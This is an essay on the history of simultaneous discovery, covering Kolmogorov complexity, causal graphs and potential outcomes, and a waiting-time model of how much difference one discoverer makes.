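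No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to search the strings of n digits and print the first whose complexity is at least n. The second program would need to contain only the first program, a few instructions and the number n, which takes about log2 n bits. For large n, it would be much shorter than n bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than n bits can print. Chaitin gave a version of this argument in his first paper on the subject, and Kolmogorov also pointed out that no method can calculate the function.

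### The invariance theorem

The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the programming language. Anyone can design a language in which the one-bit program "1" prints *War and Peace*. Solomonoff met this difficulty early. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2013) quotes her husband's recollection of the "information packing problem", his name for the problem of storing a body of data in as few bits as possible. He saw that with a suitable definition he could always pack the data into one bit, which was clearly no solution.

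The invariance theorem removes most of the difficulty. It states that there is a language A such that, for any other language B, some constant c satisfies

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c for every string x.

The constant depends on B but not on x. The proof uses Turing's universal machine:

1. Choose as A a language for a universal machine. One can then write an interpreter in A, a program that reads programs in B and carries them out.
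2. Take the shortest program for x in B and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a program in A that prints x.
3. Its length is K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.
4. If B is also universal in this sense, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant.

If each of two languages has a 10,000-bit interpreter written in the other, their measures of a string's complexity differ by at most 10,000 bits, which is 1 per cent for a string whose complexity is a million bits. A language that prints *War and Peace* from a one-bit program has no overall advantage, because its interpreter has to contain the novel in some form.

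For short strings the theorem is useless, since the constant may be far larger than the complexity itself. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of his 1965 paper, called it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. He supposed that the complexities measured in "reasonable" languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and a difference of hundreds hardly matters for a long novel. He was judging the languages people actually use, and the theorem does not guarantee that the differences will be this small.

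### Solomonoff and prediction

Solomonoff had wanted since his teens to find a general method for scientists to discover truths. At the University of Chicago he studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to base probability on the logical structure of a language. He learned from Shannon that information is closely related to probability, and reasoned that a solution to the packing problem would also yield probabilities. In the 1950s Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, introduced him to Turing machines. He also adapted the linguist Noam Chomsky's formal grammars to assign each sentence a probability.

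He brought these ideas together in a technical report of February 1960 for the Zator Company, a small firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked on information retrieval. If the shortest description of a string has N bits, he proposed giving the string the probability 2^(−N). But a string can have several descriptions, and he thought all of them should count. His fuller formula was

P(x) = 2^(−|s1|) + 2^(−|s2|) + …

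where s1, s2 and so on are the programs whose output begins with x, and |s| is the length of s.

To predict the next digit, one compares P for the data followed by 0 with P for the data followed by 1. If the shortest programs for these two continuations have 20 and 30 bits, then, ignoring longer programs, 0 is 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as 1. P is a universal prior, a set of starting probabilities that one can use without knowing what process produced the data, and then revise by Bayes's rule as more data arrive. If a change of language adds at most c bits to each program, it can reduce a probability by a factor of at most 2^c.

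Grace Solomonoff traces the invariance theorem to Ray Solomonoff's revised report of November 1960. In the abstract of the journal version, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), he described four models of prediction, only one of them expressly based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He thought that all four were probably equivalent and acknowledged that he had few rigorous results.

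### Kolmogorov and the information in a novel

Kolmogorov started from a question that Shannon had set aside, which was what it could mean to measure the information in *War and Peace* using probability. He accepted that probability was the right tool for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, which are numerous and largely unrelated. But applying it to the novel would require placing the book in a set of possible novels and giving each a probability, or else treating its scenes as a random sequence. He had the same doubts about measuring the hereditary information needed to reproduce a species.

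He therefore defined the complexity of y given x, K(y|x), as the length of the shortest program that produces y when x is supplied. The information that x conveys about y is then K(y) − K(y|x), the number of bits that knowing x saves. He called the invariance theorem for this measure his "fundamental theorem" and gave a short proof. The journal received the Russian original, *Three approaches to the definition of the concept "quantity of information"* (Kolmogorov, 1965), on 9 January 1965.

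Kolmogorov discussed randomness only in the closing paragraph. If a short program can specify a very large set of N members, almost all members have complexity close to log2 N, and he proposed to regard these as random. Two years later, in a lecture at San Remo published as *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (Kolmogorov, 1968), he argued more forcefully that information theory could and must do without probability at its foundation, and that it could define "random".

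### Chaitin's first measure

In his autobiographical account in *Information-Theoretic Incompleteness* (Chaitin, 1992), Chaitin says he first thought of defining randomness by incompressibility while answering an essay question on an entrance exam for a Columbia University programme for gifted schoolchildren. He says he then forgot the idea for a few years, until he read von Neumann and Morgenstern in his first year at college on games in which the players should choose at random. He worked it out in the summer of 1965, when he was eighteen, and City College excused him from classes that autumn to write it up.

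*On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (Chaitin, 1966) describes a scientist who watches a system and records a 1 for each second it emits a ray of light and a 0 for each second it does not. A "theory" that only lists the observations explains nothing. The shorter the program that reproduces them, the more pattern the scientist has found. Chaitin called a string patternless if it needs about as long a program as any string of the same length.

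Chaitin at first measured a string's complexity by the smallest number of states a Turing machine needs to print it, for a fixed number of tape symbols, rather than by program length in bits. The amount of information in a state depends on the size of the machine, because each row of the machine's table has to name the next state, and the names get longer as the number of states grows. Chaitin calculated that, without redundancy, a table with N states and M symbols holds about N(M − 1) log2 N bits. With three symbols, a state is therefore worth about 20 bits in a machine with a thousand states and about 40 in a machine with a million, so no additive constant can convert one measure into the other. He also studied machines that can jump only a limited distance in the table, for which the number of states needed to print the hardest strings grows in proportion to their length.

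Chaitin admitted in this paper that his definition "would seem to involve a rather arbitrary choice" of computer. He defended it by saying that both of his types of machine led to workable definitions, a much weaker claim than a theorem about all universal machines. But he already had the main step in proving such a theorem. To show that the shortest programs are themselves patternless, he added a fixed number of rows to a machine so that it could decode and imitate any other machine of the same type. He used this to compare programs and strings, not languages.

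Chaitin moved to counting bits in a second paper, published in 1969, which includes the invariance theorem. He recalls writing up all three of his theories in 1965 and calls the paper's delay inexplicable. According to the encyclopedia article *Kolmogorov complexity*, he submitted the paper in October 1966, revised it in December 1968, and cited both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov in it.

| | Solomonoff | Kolmogorov | Chaitin |
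|---|---|---|---|
| First known document | Report of February 1960 | Paper received January 1965 | Paper received October 1965 |
| Aim | Prediction | Information in single objects, then randomness | Randomness of finite strings |
| What he measured | Combined weight of all programs for a string | Bits in the shortest program | States in the smallest machine, later bits |
| Invariance theorem | Report of November 1960 | 1965, with a proof | 1969 |

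### The repair of the 1970s

None of the bit-counting definitions required a program to show where it ended, so joining a program for x to a program for y took extra bits to mark the boundary. Kolmogorov found that for this reason a basic rule of Shannon's theory, that the information in a pair is the information in x plus the information in y given x, held only approximately, with an error that grows logarithmically. He said that this had delayed the theory's development. The problem was worse for Solomonoff's sum, which can grow without limit unless some rule excludes programs padded with useless bits at the end.

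The solution is to allow only self-delimiting programs, none of which is the beginning of another. Levin in Moscow and Chaitin, who was visiting IBM's research centre in New York State, found it independently and published it in 1974 and 1975. Chaitin then realised that the Turing machines in his first paper had already used self-delimiting programs, and that he had been wrong to drop the feature when he switched to bits.

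The repair also connected Solomonoff's probabilities with Kolmogorov's lengths. If a universal machine is fed coin tosses as input, and m(x) is the probability that it prints exactly x and stops, then −log2 m(x) equals the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for x, to within a constant. Including the longer programs, as Solomonoff insisted, therefore changes the probability only by a bounded factor.

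### Why Kolmogorov's name?

Kolmogorov's 1965 paper lists only two references, a Russian textbook on computable functions and an article of his own. He later acknowledged at San Remo that, as far as he knew, Solomonoff had published the idea first, and said that he had reached similar conclusions himself in 1963 and 1964, before becoming aware of Solomonoff's work. He shared the credit for the invariance theorem with Solomonoff and mentioned that Chaitin had independently developed one of the definitions of randomness. Chaitin reported in a footnote to his 1966 paper that he had since learned of Kolmogorov's article, which put forward "essentially the definition offered here".

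Even so, the measure became known as Kolmogorov complexity. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on it, name the universal prior after Solomonoff and the complexity of descriptions after Kolmogorov. Vitányi, whom Grace Solomonoff quotes, explains that Solomonoff invented the prior with complexity "as a side product", several years before anyone else. The name is partly fair, since Kolmogorov made complexity his subject and Solomonoff used it as a means to something else. But fame must have helped too. Li has called the name an example of the Matthew effect, Merton's term for the tendency to give credit to scientists who are already famous. Kolmogorov also had gifted younger colleagues to take up the idea, while Solomonoff worked largely alone, and students at his lectures fell asleep or left by the side door.

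### The missing twenty years

The proof of the invariance theorem takes a few lines given a universal machine, which Turing described in 1936. But nobody is known to have written the idea down until 1960, and then three people did so within six years.

The delay arose partly because nobody had Shannon's theory to build on before 1948, and few people wrote programs before the 1950s. Chaitin had used computers at school, and he treated the Turing machine as a general-purpose computer that one could ask practical questions about. Solomonoff found much of formal logic incomprehensible until he saw it in terms of machines.

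But Church had come close in 1940. The survey *predictability and randomness* relates that Richard von Mises tried in 1919 to define randomness for infinite sequences. He proposed that the proportion of 1s should settle at the same value in the whole sequence and in any part selected by a rule fixed in advance. Church made this exact by requiring the rule to be computable. One of the discoverers of computability had therefore applied it to randomness twenty years before Solomonoff's report, but without considering the length of programs. The problem he had inherited concerned limits of frequencies in infinite sequences, where the length of a description never comes up. Kolmogorov later noted that a sequence can satisfy Church's definition even though the complexity of its first n digits grows only as fast as log n. As late as 1963, however, Kolmogorov himself published a refinement of von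 Mises's approach.

Shannon, the founder of information theory, also came close to algorithmic complexity. In a 1956 paper on universal machines, which Chaitin cites, he suggested measuring a Turing machine's calculating ability by multiplying its number of states by its number of symbols. He did not use machine size to measure the information in a machine's output.

Kolmogorov said that many people in information theory had long seen the need for a measure that applied to individual objects. Perhaps they stopped, as Solomonoff nearly did, when they found that a suitable code can reduce any given object to one bit. A universal machine solves this problem, but only someone who already wanted to measure descriptions would have had a reason to use it that way. This is a conjecture, since they left no record of trying, but it fits Solomonoff's account of his own progress. If it is right, one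 cannot reliably infer when the field was ready from the date of the universal machine.

### One discovery or two?

Kolmogorov's and Chaitin's work clearly meets the test of sameness. They counted different things at first, but both defined a random string as one that needs about as large a program as possible, and Chaitin recognised his own definition in Kolmogorov's. Solomonoff also reached the result, with both the shortest description and the invariance theorem, but his framework was a theory of prediction. Minsky blurred this difference in a 2010 remark that appears on the web page *Algorithmic Information Theory*, where he credits all three with discovering "Algorithmic Probability", which in the 1960s was Solomonoff's idea alone.

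Under Patinkin's rule, authors get credit only for their central message, so Kolmogorov and Chaitin would get credit for complexity and Solomonoff for the universal prior. That seems a little harsh, because the two quantities turned out to be closely related. But nobody had proved the relation in the 1960s, so it cannot show that the three men had the same framework at the time.

The evidence that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin worked independently is good, although it rests partly on their own accounts. Kolmogorov gave up priority when he acknowledged Solomonoff, which makes his account of how he reached the idea easier to believe. Chaitin submitted his first paper only nine months after a new Russian journal received Kolmogorov's, and he measured complexity in a different unit, which is further evidence that he had not copied. The case for his bit-counting paper is weaker, because he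 knew the others' work by the time it appeared. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf produced a lasting definition of random infinite sequences in 1966, but he does not count as a fourth discoverer of complexity because he had worked on Kolmogorov's idea in Moscow in 1964 and 1965.

Solomonoff was about four years ahead of Kolmogorov, who was one or two years ahead of Chaitin. Neither of them needed Solomonoff's work, so he sped up the discovery of the complexity measure by about four years at most, and probably by less. There is no similar limit for the universal prior. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin made it rigorous in 1970, after Kolmogorov had publicly directed readers to Solomonoff's paper, so their work does not show how long the prior would have taken to appear without Solomonoff.

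## Causal graphs, 1986 to 1995

Probability theory has a standard notation for the chance that Y = 1 among cases where X is observed to be 1, but none for the chance that Y = 1 if someone intervenes to set X to 1. The warning that correlation is not causation means that these two chances can differ. Between 1986 and 1995, James Robins, a physician who became an epidemiologist at Harvard, worked out how to calculate the second chance from observations. So did the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl in Los Angeles.

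### Seeing and setting

In a hypothetical job-training programme, X is 1 for people who enrol, Y is 1 for people who later find work, and Z is 1 for people who were already well educated. Half the population is well educated, and 80 per cent of this group enrol, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Among those who enrol, 60 per cent of the well educated and 20 per cent of the others find work.

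In a population of 1,000, then, 400 well-educated people and 100 others enrol. Of these, 240 of the well educated and 20 of the others find work, so a person observed to have enrolled has a 260 in 500, or 0.52, chance of finding work. If the government enrolled all 1,000 people, 300 of the well educated and 100 of the others would find work, a chance of 0.40.

Seeing: P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

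Setting: P(Y = 1 | set X = 1) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Both lines use the same success rates but weight them differently. The line for seeing uses the share of well-educated people among those who enrol, and the line for setting uses their share of the whole population.

The second calculation is old. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace it to 1844, and early epidemiologists called it direct standardisation. But nobody had a general way to tell when it gives the right answer. Suppose that Z = 1 instead means holding a certificate, which 80 per cent of participants earn and 20 per cent of other people get by some other route. The data could be exactly the same, but putting everyone through the programme would now give 80 per cent of them the certificate, and the right answer would be 0.52. An investigator cannot tell the two cases apart from observations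 of X, Y and Z alone, however many there are. The investigator has to know from some other source which variable influences which, and needs a language for writing it down.

### The older lines

Several disciplines already had part of such a language. In path diagrams published in 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a number for the strength of the influence. His method assumed that effects are proportional to their causes. In economics, Trygve Haavelmo (1943) and others treated each equation of a model as a separate mechanism. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

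Statisticians took a different approach, in which each unit has one potential outcome for each treatment. Jerzy Neyman used it to analyse randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation in 1974. In the training example, Y(1) is a person's outcome if they enrol and Y(0) is their outcome if they don't. Each person has both potential outcomes, but researchers can observe only one.

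Together, Wright's arrows and Strotz and Wold's deletion come close to the theory of the 1990s. But the arrows were used in genetics and later sociology, and the deletion in econometrics. Most statisticians held that only a randomised experiment could establish a cause, so they had little reason to look for either.

### Robins and treatments that change over time

Robins came to the problem from medicine. In *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, his long-standing collaborators Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) describe how he helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases. Lawyers kept asking him whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a death or illness. He took statistics classes to learn how to answer, and was dismayed to find that this was the one question the subject excluded from formal discussion.

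Robins focused on the healthy worker survivor effect. Sick workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the people with the longest exposure are unusually healthy and a harmful chemical can look safe. His long 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, dealt with any treatment or exposure that both responds to a person's health and affects it.

Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate his method with HIV patients whom doctors may treat at two times. Between the two, the doctors measure each patient's CD4 count, a sign of how well the immune system is working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of patients who receive the first treatment then have a high count. Of patients treated both times, 90 per cent survive if their count was high and 50 per cent if it was low. Treating everybody twice would give a survival rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3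 × 0.5, or 78 per cent. But if the doctors give the second treatment to 80 per cent of patients with low counts and only 20 per cent of those with high ones, most of the patients treated twice will have low counts, and only about 65 per cent of all those treated twice will survive.

The usual remedy, comparing patients who have the same count, fails here. It removes the doctors' bias towards sicker patients, but it also hides whatever good the first treatment did by raising the count. Robins's solution, the g-formula, is to write the probability of a patient's whole history as a product of steps in order of time, delete the factors for the treatment decisions and add up over everything else. For the training programme the product is

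P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

Deleting the middle factor and summing over the two values of z gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Robins justified the deletion with potential outcomes. If, among equally educated people, those who enrol and those who stay away would do equally well in the programme, then the success rate of those who enrol is the rate the whole group would have if everyone enrolled.

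James Robins drew the possible histories as an event tree, which branches at every treatment and every measurement. He called the method graphical, and in 1987 he summarised it for epidemiologists as *A graphical approach to the identification and estimation of causal parameters*. But a tree grows quickly, since four yes-or-no variables produce 16 histories and ten produce 1,024. A graph with one point for each variable needs only ten points for those ten variables.

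### The manipulation theorem

The Pittsburgh group wanted to find causes in data from the social sciences. As Scheines recalls, they had an automatic procedure for correcting a given causal model by 1984, and they heard of Pearl's work on Bayes networks only in 1988, through their contacts in artificial intelligence. Pearl used these networks, which are graphs of arrows without loops, to represent uncertain knowledge in computers. They come with a rule called d-separation, which shows what each variable can reveal about the others:

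- If A influences B and B influences C, then A is informative about C, but not once B is known.
- If B influences both A and C, the same holds.
- If A and C both influence B, the rule runs the other way. A and C may be unrelated until B is known, and then become related. If education and luck both help people to find work, someone who found work without an education was probably lucky.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, added a variable for the policy itself (their example is a ban on smoking), with an arrow to whatever the policy changes. In the training example the arrow runs from the policy to X, and d-separation shows which probabilities stay the same when the government switches the policy on. P(z) and P(y | x, z) stay the same, but P(y | x) changes because enrolling no longer indicates a good education. The manipulation theorem gives the new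 probabilities by replacing the factor for X and keeping the factors for all the other variables. If the new factor makes X equal 1 for everyone, the answer is again 0.40. The theorem also covers weaker policies, such as a cigarette tax that reduces smoking but leaves income some influence over who smokes.

The book by Spirtes and colleagues provided a way to search for the graph, which Robins's paper lacked. Robins relied on an epidemiologist to know which variables to measure and how they were related. Spirtes and colleagues wrote algorithms that infer as much of the graph as possible from the pattern of independence in the data, then work out which predictions hold for every graph consistent with that pattern. Pearl and his student Thomas Verma were also working on inferring causes from data, but the Pittsburgh book combined the search with predicting the effects of policies.

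One of the book's examples concerns a marsh grass in the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina. The biologist Rick Linthurst had measured fourteen properties of soil samples to find out which of them affected the growth of the grass. One standard regression selected potassium and copper, and two others selected acidity, magnesium, calcium and copper. The search algorithm connected growth directly to acidity alone. In Linthurst's greenhouse experiment, acidity affected growth at every level of salt, while salt mattered only at an intermediate acidity that rarely occurred in the field samples. These results agree well with the algorithm's, though Spirtes and colleagues already had Linthurst's thesis, which included the experiment, when they wrote.

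### Pearl's calculus

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) returned to the economists' equations. Each variable in a graph is a function, of any form, of the variables with arrows into it and a random disturbance. The training programme has one equation for Z, one for X in terms of Z, and one for Y in terms of X and Z. To set X to 1, one deletes the equation for X and substitutes X = 1 in the equation for Y. The resulting truncated factorisation is the product above without its middle factor, so it too gives 0.40. Pearl wrote this operation as "set" and later as "do", which became standard. Robins had used "g = a" for the same purpose in 1986.

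For cases where some common causes are unmeasured, Pearl devised three rules for turning a statement about setting into statements about seeing. One can paraphrase them as follows:

1. Ignore an observation if the graph shows that it is irrelevant once the intervention has taken place.
2. Treat setting a variable as seeing it if no unblocked path enters the variable from behind, through its own causes.
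3. Ignore an intervention if the graph shows that it has no influence on the outcome.

The training example first splits the population by education. Enrolling cannot change a person's earlier education, so rule 3 leaves both weights at 0.5. Within each group, nothing else influences both enrolment and work, so by rule 2 the success rates are the observed 0.6 and 0.2. If Z is the certificate, rule 3 does not apply, because enrolling influences whether a person gets the certificate.

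These rules, known as the do-calculus, also lead to answers that nobody would have reached by standardisation. Pearl's example is smoking, with an unobserved gene that may encourage both the habit and lung cancer. Suppose that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the gene has no direct effect on tar. With invented numbers, half the population smokes, and 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have tar deposits. The cancer rates are:

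| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 2% |

Smokers as a group then have a cancer rate of 19 per cent and non-smokers 3 per cent. Two steps show how much of this gap smoking causes. First, nothing confounds smoking with tar, so smoking raises the chance of tar from 10 to 90 per cent. Second, the gene confounds tar with cancer only through smoking, so one can estimate tar's effect separately for smokers and non-smokers and average the results. This shows that tar raises the cancer rate from 6 to 16 per cent. Combining the steps gives a cancer rate of 15 per cent if everyone smoked and 7 per cent if nobody did. Smoking therefore causes half of the 16-point gap, and one can calculate this without measuring the gene.

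Spirtes and colleagues had considered almost the same case, in which a genotype affected both smoking and cancer, and smoking led to cancer through tar deposits. With enough other measurements, their algorithm could establish that smoking caused cancer, but it could not predict the cancer rate if smoking were banned. They warned that it might report an answer as unknown even when the answer could in principle be calculated. Pearl had an easier task than they did because he took the graph as given.

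In *Discussion of paper by J. Pearl*, printed with the paper in the journal *Biometrika*, the statisticians Cox and Wermuth judged that situations where one could make the trick's assumptions with any confidence "seem likely to be exceptional". David Freedman, also commenting, welcomed the gain in clarity but wrote that the assumptions now had to be tested. Pearl had already acknowledged that observational studies usually cannot test them. He also left open whether his three rules were enough to derive every answer that a graph permits. In 2006, Huang and Valtorta proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that they are.

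| | Starting problem | How one sets X | What it added | Work it built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins, 1986 | Long exposures at work | Choose a branch of an event tree | Treatments that change over time | Neyman, Rubin |
| Spirtes and colleagues, 1993 | Finding causes in non-experimental data | Switch on a policy variable | Predictions from a partly known graph | Pearl's book of 1988, Rubin |
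| Pearl, 1995 | Combining causal knowledge with data | Delete an equation | Rules for unmeasured common causes | Spirtes and colleagues, Robins, the economists, Wright |

### Are potential outcomes and graphs the same discovery?

The case for a single discovery is that one can translate between the two languages. Solving Pearl's equations for Y after setting X to 1 gives the potential outcome Y(1), as Pearl pointed out in 1995. Spirtes and colleagues had already derived the main rules of Rubin's school from a special case of the manipulation theorem. In the other direction, Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, applied d-separation to Robins's 1986 model and obtained a simpler version of the do-calculus.

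Rubin and the economist Guido Imbens objected in the *Biometrika* discussion that much of what investigators know does not fit conveniently into a graph. A doctor may know that a treatment helps sick patients and does nothing for healthy ones. One can write this down directly with potential outcomes, but an arrow from treatment to outcome shows only that there is some effect. Imbens has since argued that potential outcomes also suit economics better, because supply and demand curves already describe what people would do at each price. Pearl disputed one such claim on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*. He has also complained that Rubin dismissed graphs in 2009 as "non-scientific ad-hockery".

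In the same discussion, Glymour, Spirtes and their statistician colleague Stephen Fienberg gave the best argument for graphs. To use potential outcomes, an investigator has to judge directly whether actual and hypothetical quantities are independent, and even experts do this badly. The three had heard many people with statistical training deny that two independent quantities become dependent once their sum is known, give or take some random error. Anyone who draws the graph can see this from the rule about common effects.

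The two models also differ slightly in their mathematics. Pearl's usually assumes that the random disturbances in its equations are independent. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, this makes it a special case of Robins's model, which allows some dependence between what would happen to a person under one treatment and under another. No randomised trial could detect such dependence, since nobody receives both treatments at once. The assumption doesn't affect the 0.40, but it can affect the answer to the question the lawyers asked Robins, which is about one person who has already fallen ill.

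Potential outcomes and graphs look like two frameworks for one set of results, much as the lambda calculus and the Turing machine were. The translation between them is more exact than the loose resemblance Kuhn found among the pioneers of energy conservation. But people who could translate between them have argued for thirty years about which framework to think in, so the choice evidently affects how they work.

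### Rediscovery and exchange

Pearl and the Pittsburgh group were in close touch, although the dates alone might suggest simultaneous discovery. Fienberg conjectured a special case of the manipulation theorem in a seminar in 1991, and the Pittsburgh group published one the same year. Their book and Pearl's first paper on graphs and interventions both came out in 1993. Spirtes and colleagues wrote that Pearl's 1988 book had shown them how to connect independence with causal structure in general, and that this connection "proved essential". They also thanked Pearl and his students for letters and conversations. Pearl wrote that their book had inspired much of his 1995 paper and was the first to propose a graphical account of manipulation.

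Robins worked separately from both. Wang and colleagues state that Spirtes and colleagues and Pearl later rediscovered his formula independently. Robins is one of the three authors of that review and has a stake in who came first, but the record supports the claim for the Pittsburgh group. They wrote in their book that people had tacitly used the manipulation theorem "innumerable times" but seemed never to have formulated it explicitly. They would hardly have written that if they had known Robins's paper, which had presented the formula seven years earlier. Their bibliography lists neither Robins nor Strotz and Wold.

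They missed Robins's paper for understandable reasons. Robins had no formal training in statistics and used his own notation, which Richardson and Rotnitzky admit makes the paper hard to read. He published it in a journal of mathematical modelling, and his work on changing treatments did not appear in a major statistical journal until 1992, after many rejections. The claim of independence is harder to assess for Pearl. By 1995 he was citing the page of Robins's paper that contains the formula, and he thanked Robins for advice, but he may still have reached the formula by himself in 1993.

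This looks much more like a slow convergence of disciplines than a simultaneous multiple discovery. Merton explained multiple discoveries by a common stock of knowledge, but epidemiologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists each had their own stock, with little overlap until the 1990s. They were also working on different problems. Later histories still differ by discipline. Robins's collaborators begin theirs with Neyman and Rubin, while Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues trace the theory of interventions from Strotz and Wold to their own work of 1993, and from there to the full theory of prediction.

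The formula passes the test of sameness. Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes wrote in 1995 that Robins's method and Pearl's seem to give the same results wherever both apply, and *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) works through an example in which the do-calculus leads to a simple case of the g-formula. The frameworks differ in their basic concepts and in their uses. Robins and the Pittsburgh group clearly discovered the formula independently, and Pearl may have too. Robins was seven years ahead of the Pittsburgh group, so he can have brought the formula forward by seven years at most.

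The two groups that built the graphical theory relied on each other, so their work doesn't set a limit on how long either would have taken alone. The Pittsburgh group might have managed without Pearl, since by 1987 they had their own graphical account of when correlations vanish in linear models, but they would probably have taken longer to reach the general case. No one besides Pearl is known to have found the do-calculus. Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes pointed out that its rules can be derived from the assumptions of the Pittsburgh group's 1993 book by treating an intervention as a policy variable. The group could therefore have derived the calculus, but Fienberg, Glymour and Spirtes had already seen Pearl's paper when they made this point.

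## How much difference one discoverer makes

We can put an upper limit on how many years sooner a discovery came because of one person only when someone else made the same discovery independently. Shannon's theorem on rare errors and Pearl's do-calculus have no known second discoverer, and such discoveries matter most to the lone-genius account.

### Wentworth's advice and the replies

In 2024 John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who considers Shannon's theory a singleton, argued that people who want their own research to make a difference should study singletons, discoveries that nobody else was close to, because a discovery that others would soon have made anyway changes little. He recommended studying multiples to learn which parts of history were predictable. He could find long lists of multiples but no list of singletons, so he asked for examples and offered a few of his own, including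 penicillin, Pasteur's germ theory of disease and Einstein's special relativity.

The reasoning is sound, but using it requires knowing which discoveries nobody else was close to. Wentworth chose penicillin because people had noticed about thirty years earlier that moulds kill bacteria, and he believed nobody had investigated this as a medicine since. But Ernest Duchesne, a French army medical student, reported in an 1897 thesis that hardly anyone read that a *Penicillium* mould protected guinea pigs from normally lethal doses of bacteria.

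One critic replied that a singleton is hard to verify unless other scientists neglected it for a long time, as they neglected Mendel's paper. If scientists take up a discovery at once, it may be a forestalled multiple, and nobody learns how close the rivals were. Neglect gives rivals a chance to make the discovery independently, but it also means the original discovery makes little difference in the meantime. The critic was prepared to consider testimony from everyone in a small field that none of them had been close, but those scientists might just be gracious, and they could not speak for their own students.

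A result that was lost, then recovered and immediately valued, would be better evidence. Évariste Galois's work comes close. He died in 1832, and his main paper on which equations can be solved by a formula was not published until 1846. Historians know of nobody else who found the theory in those fourteen years, and mathematicians built on it once it was in print. But Niels Abel, who had been working on the same question and was the person most likely to find the theory independently, had died in 1829.

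Another reply was that even a small speed-up can be valuable. Suppose that important discoveries form a chain, one a year, in which each depends on the last and is worth a billion dollars a year. Someone who makes one of them a year early also brings all the later ones forward a year, which adds a billion dollars every year for as long as the chain continues. This is a good defence of people who make multiples, but it holds only if nothing else was delaying the next discovery. If the next step also needs an instrument that nobody has built yet, it will come no sooner, and the only gain is from having the first discovery a year early.

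Another difficulty with Wentworth's advice is that a list of singletons leaves out people who worked alone on a problem nobody else cared about and found nothing. Merton made the same complaint about the record of popular problems. Without a record of those failures, we cannot tell whether the successful loners had better methods or better luck.

### A waiting-time model

Suppose that four teams work on a problem without hearing from one another, and that each has a success rate of 5 per cent a year. Successes come at random, as on Price's apple tree, but spread over time instead of over apples. If the teams' rates add up to λ, then

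chance of a solution within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

average wait for a solution = 1/λ

The four teams have a combined rate of 0.20 per year, so the average wait is 5 years. Without one of them, the rate falls to 0.15 and the wait grows to 6.7 years. Each team therefore brings the discovery forward by 1.7 years on average.

Now suppose one team has a rate of 14 per cent a year and the other three have 2 per cent each. The combined rate is still 20 per cent and the average wait is still 5 years, but without the strong team the average wait would be 16.7 years. The strong team therefore brings the discovery forward by 11.7 years on average, and each weak team by about half a year.

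| | Four equal teams | One strong team, three weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| Average wait without one equal team, or without the strong team | 6.7 years | 16.7 years |
| Chance of success within 5 years | 63% | 63% |
| The same chance without that team | 53% | 26% |
| Chance that an unaware rival finishes within a year of the first success | 14% | 9% |

The equal teams resemble Kroeber's picture of science, and the unequal teams resemble Galton's. The time taken to solve the problem is not enough, alone, to tell which picture is right.

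The third and fourth rows add a deadline, after which a solution may be worth much less, as a vaccine is once an epidemic has passed. If the deadline is five years away, four equal teams have a 63 per cent chance of meeting it and three have 53 per cent. The other three would almost certainly solve the problem eventually, but losing the fourth turns success into failure about one time in ten. A discoverer can therefore make a difference even if others would have solved the problem later.

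A team's contribution also looks larger once it has won. Before anyone has succeeded, each of the four equal teams can expect to save the world 1.7 years. Once one succeeds, the other three would need another 6.7 years on average, so the winner has saved the world that long. The two figures are consistent because each team had a one in four chance of winning. Even if a biographer proves that the world would have waited nearly seven more years without his subject, that does not show the subject was any better than the rivals. One of the four was bound to come first, and when few people are working on a hard problem, the winner's lead is usually long.

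### What a missing rival shows

The model can show how strongly the absence of a rival suggests that the discoverer was exceptional, if we assume that the other teams never hear of the first success and keep working.

With equal teams, the remaining three have a combined rate of 0.15, so the chance that one of them finishes within a year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14 per cent. With unequal teams, the chance depends on which team finishes first. In 70 per cent of cases it is the strong team, and the chance that one of its weak rivals finishes within a year is 6 per cent. In the other 30 per cent, the strong team is still at work, and the chance is 16 per cent. The weighted average is 9 per cent.

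In 86 per cent of cases with equal teams and 91 per cent of cases with unequal ones, no rival appears within the year. Someone who started out thinking equal teams and a dominant team equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a dominant team only from 50 to 51 per cent when no rival appears. A rival who does appear within the year is somewhat better evidence, though still inconclusive, and raises the probability of equal teams from 50 to 61 per cent.

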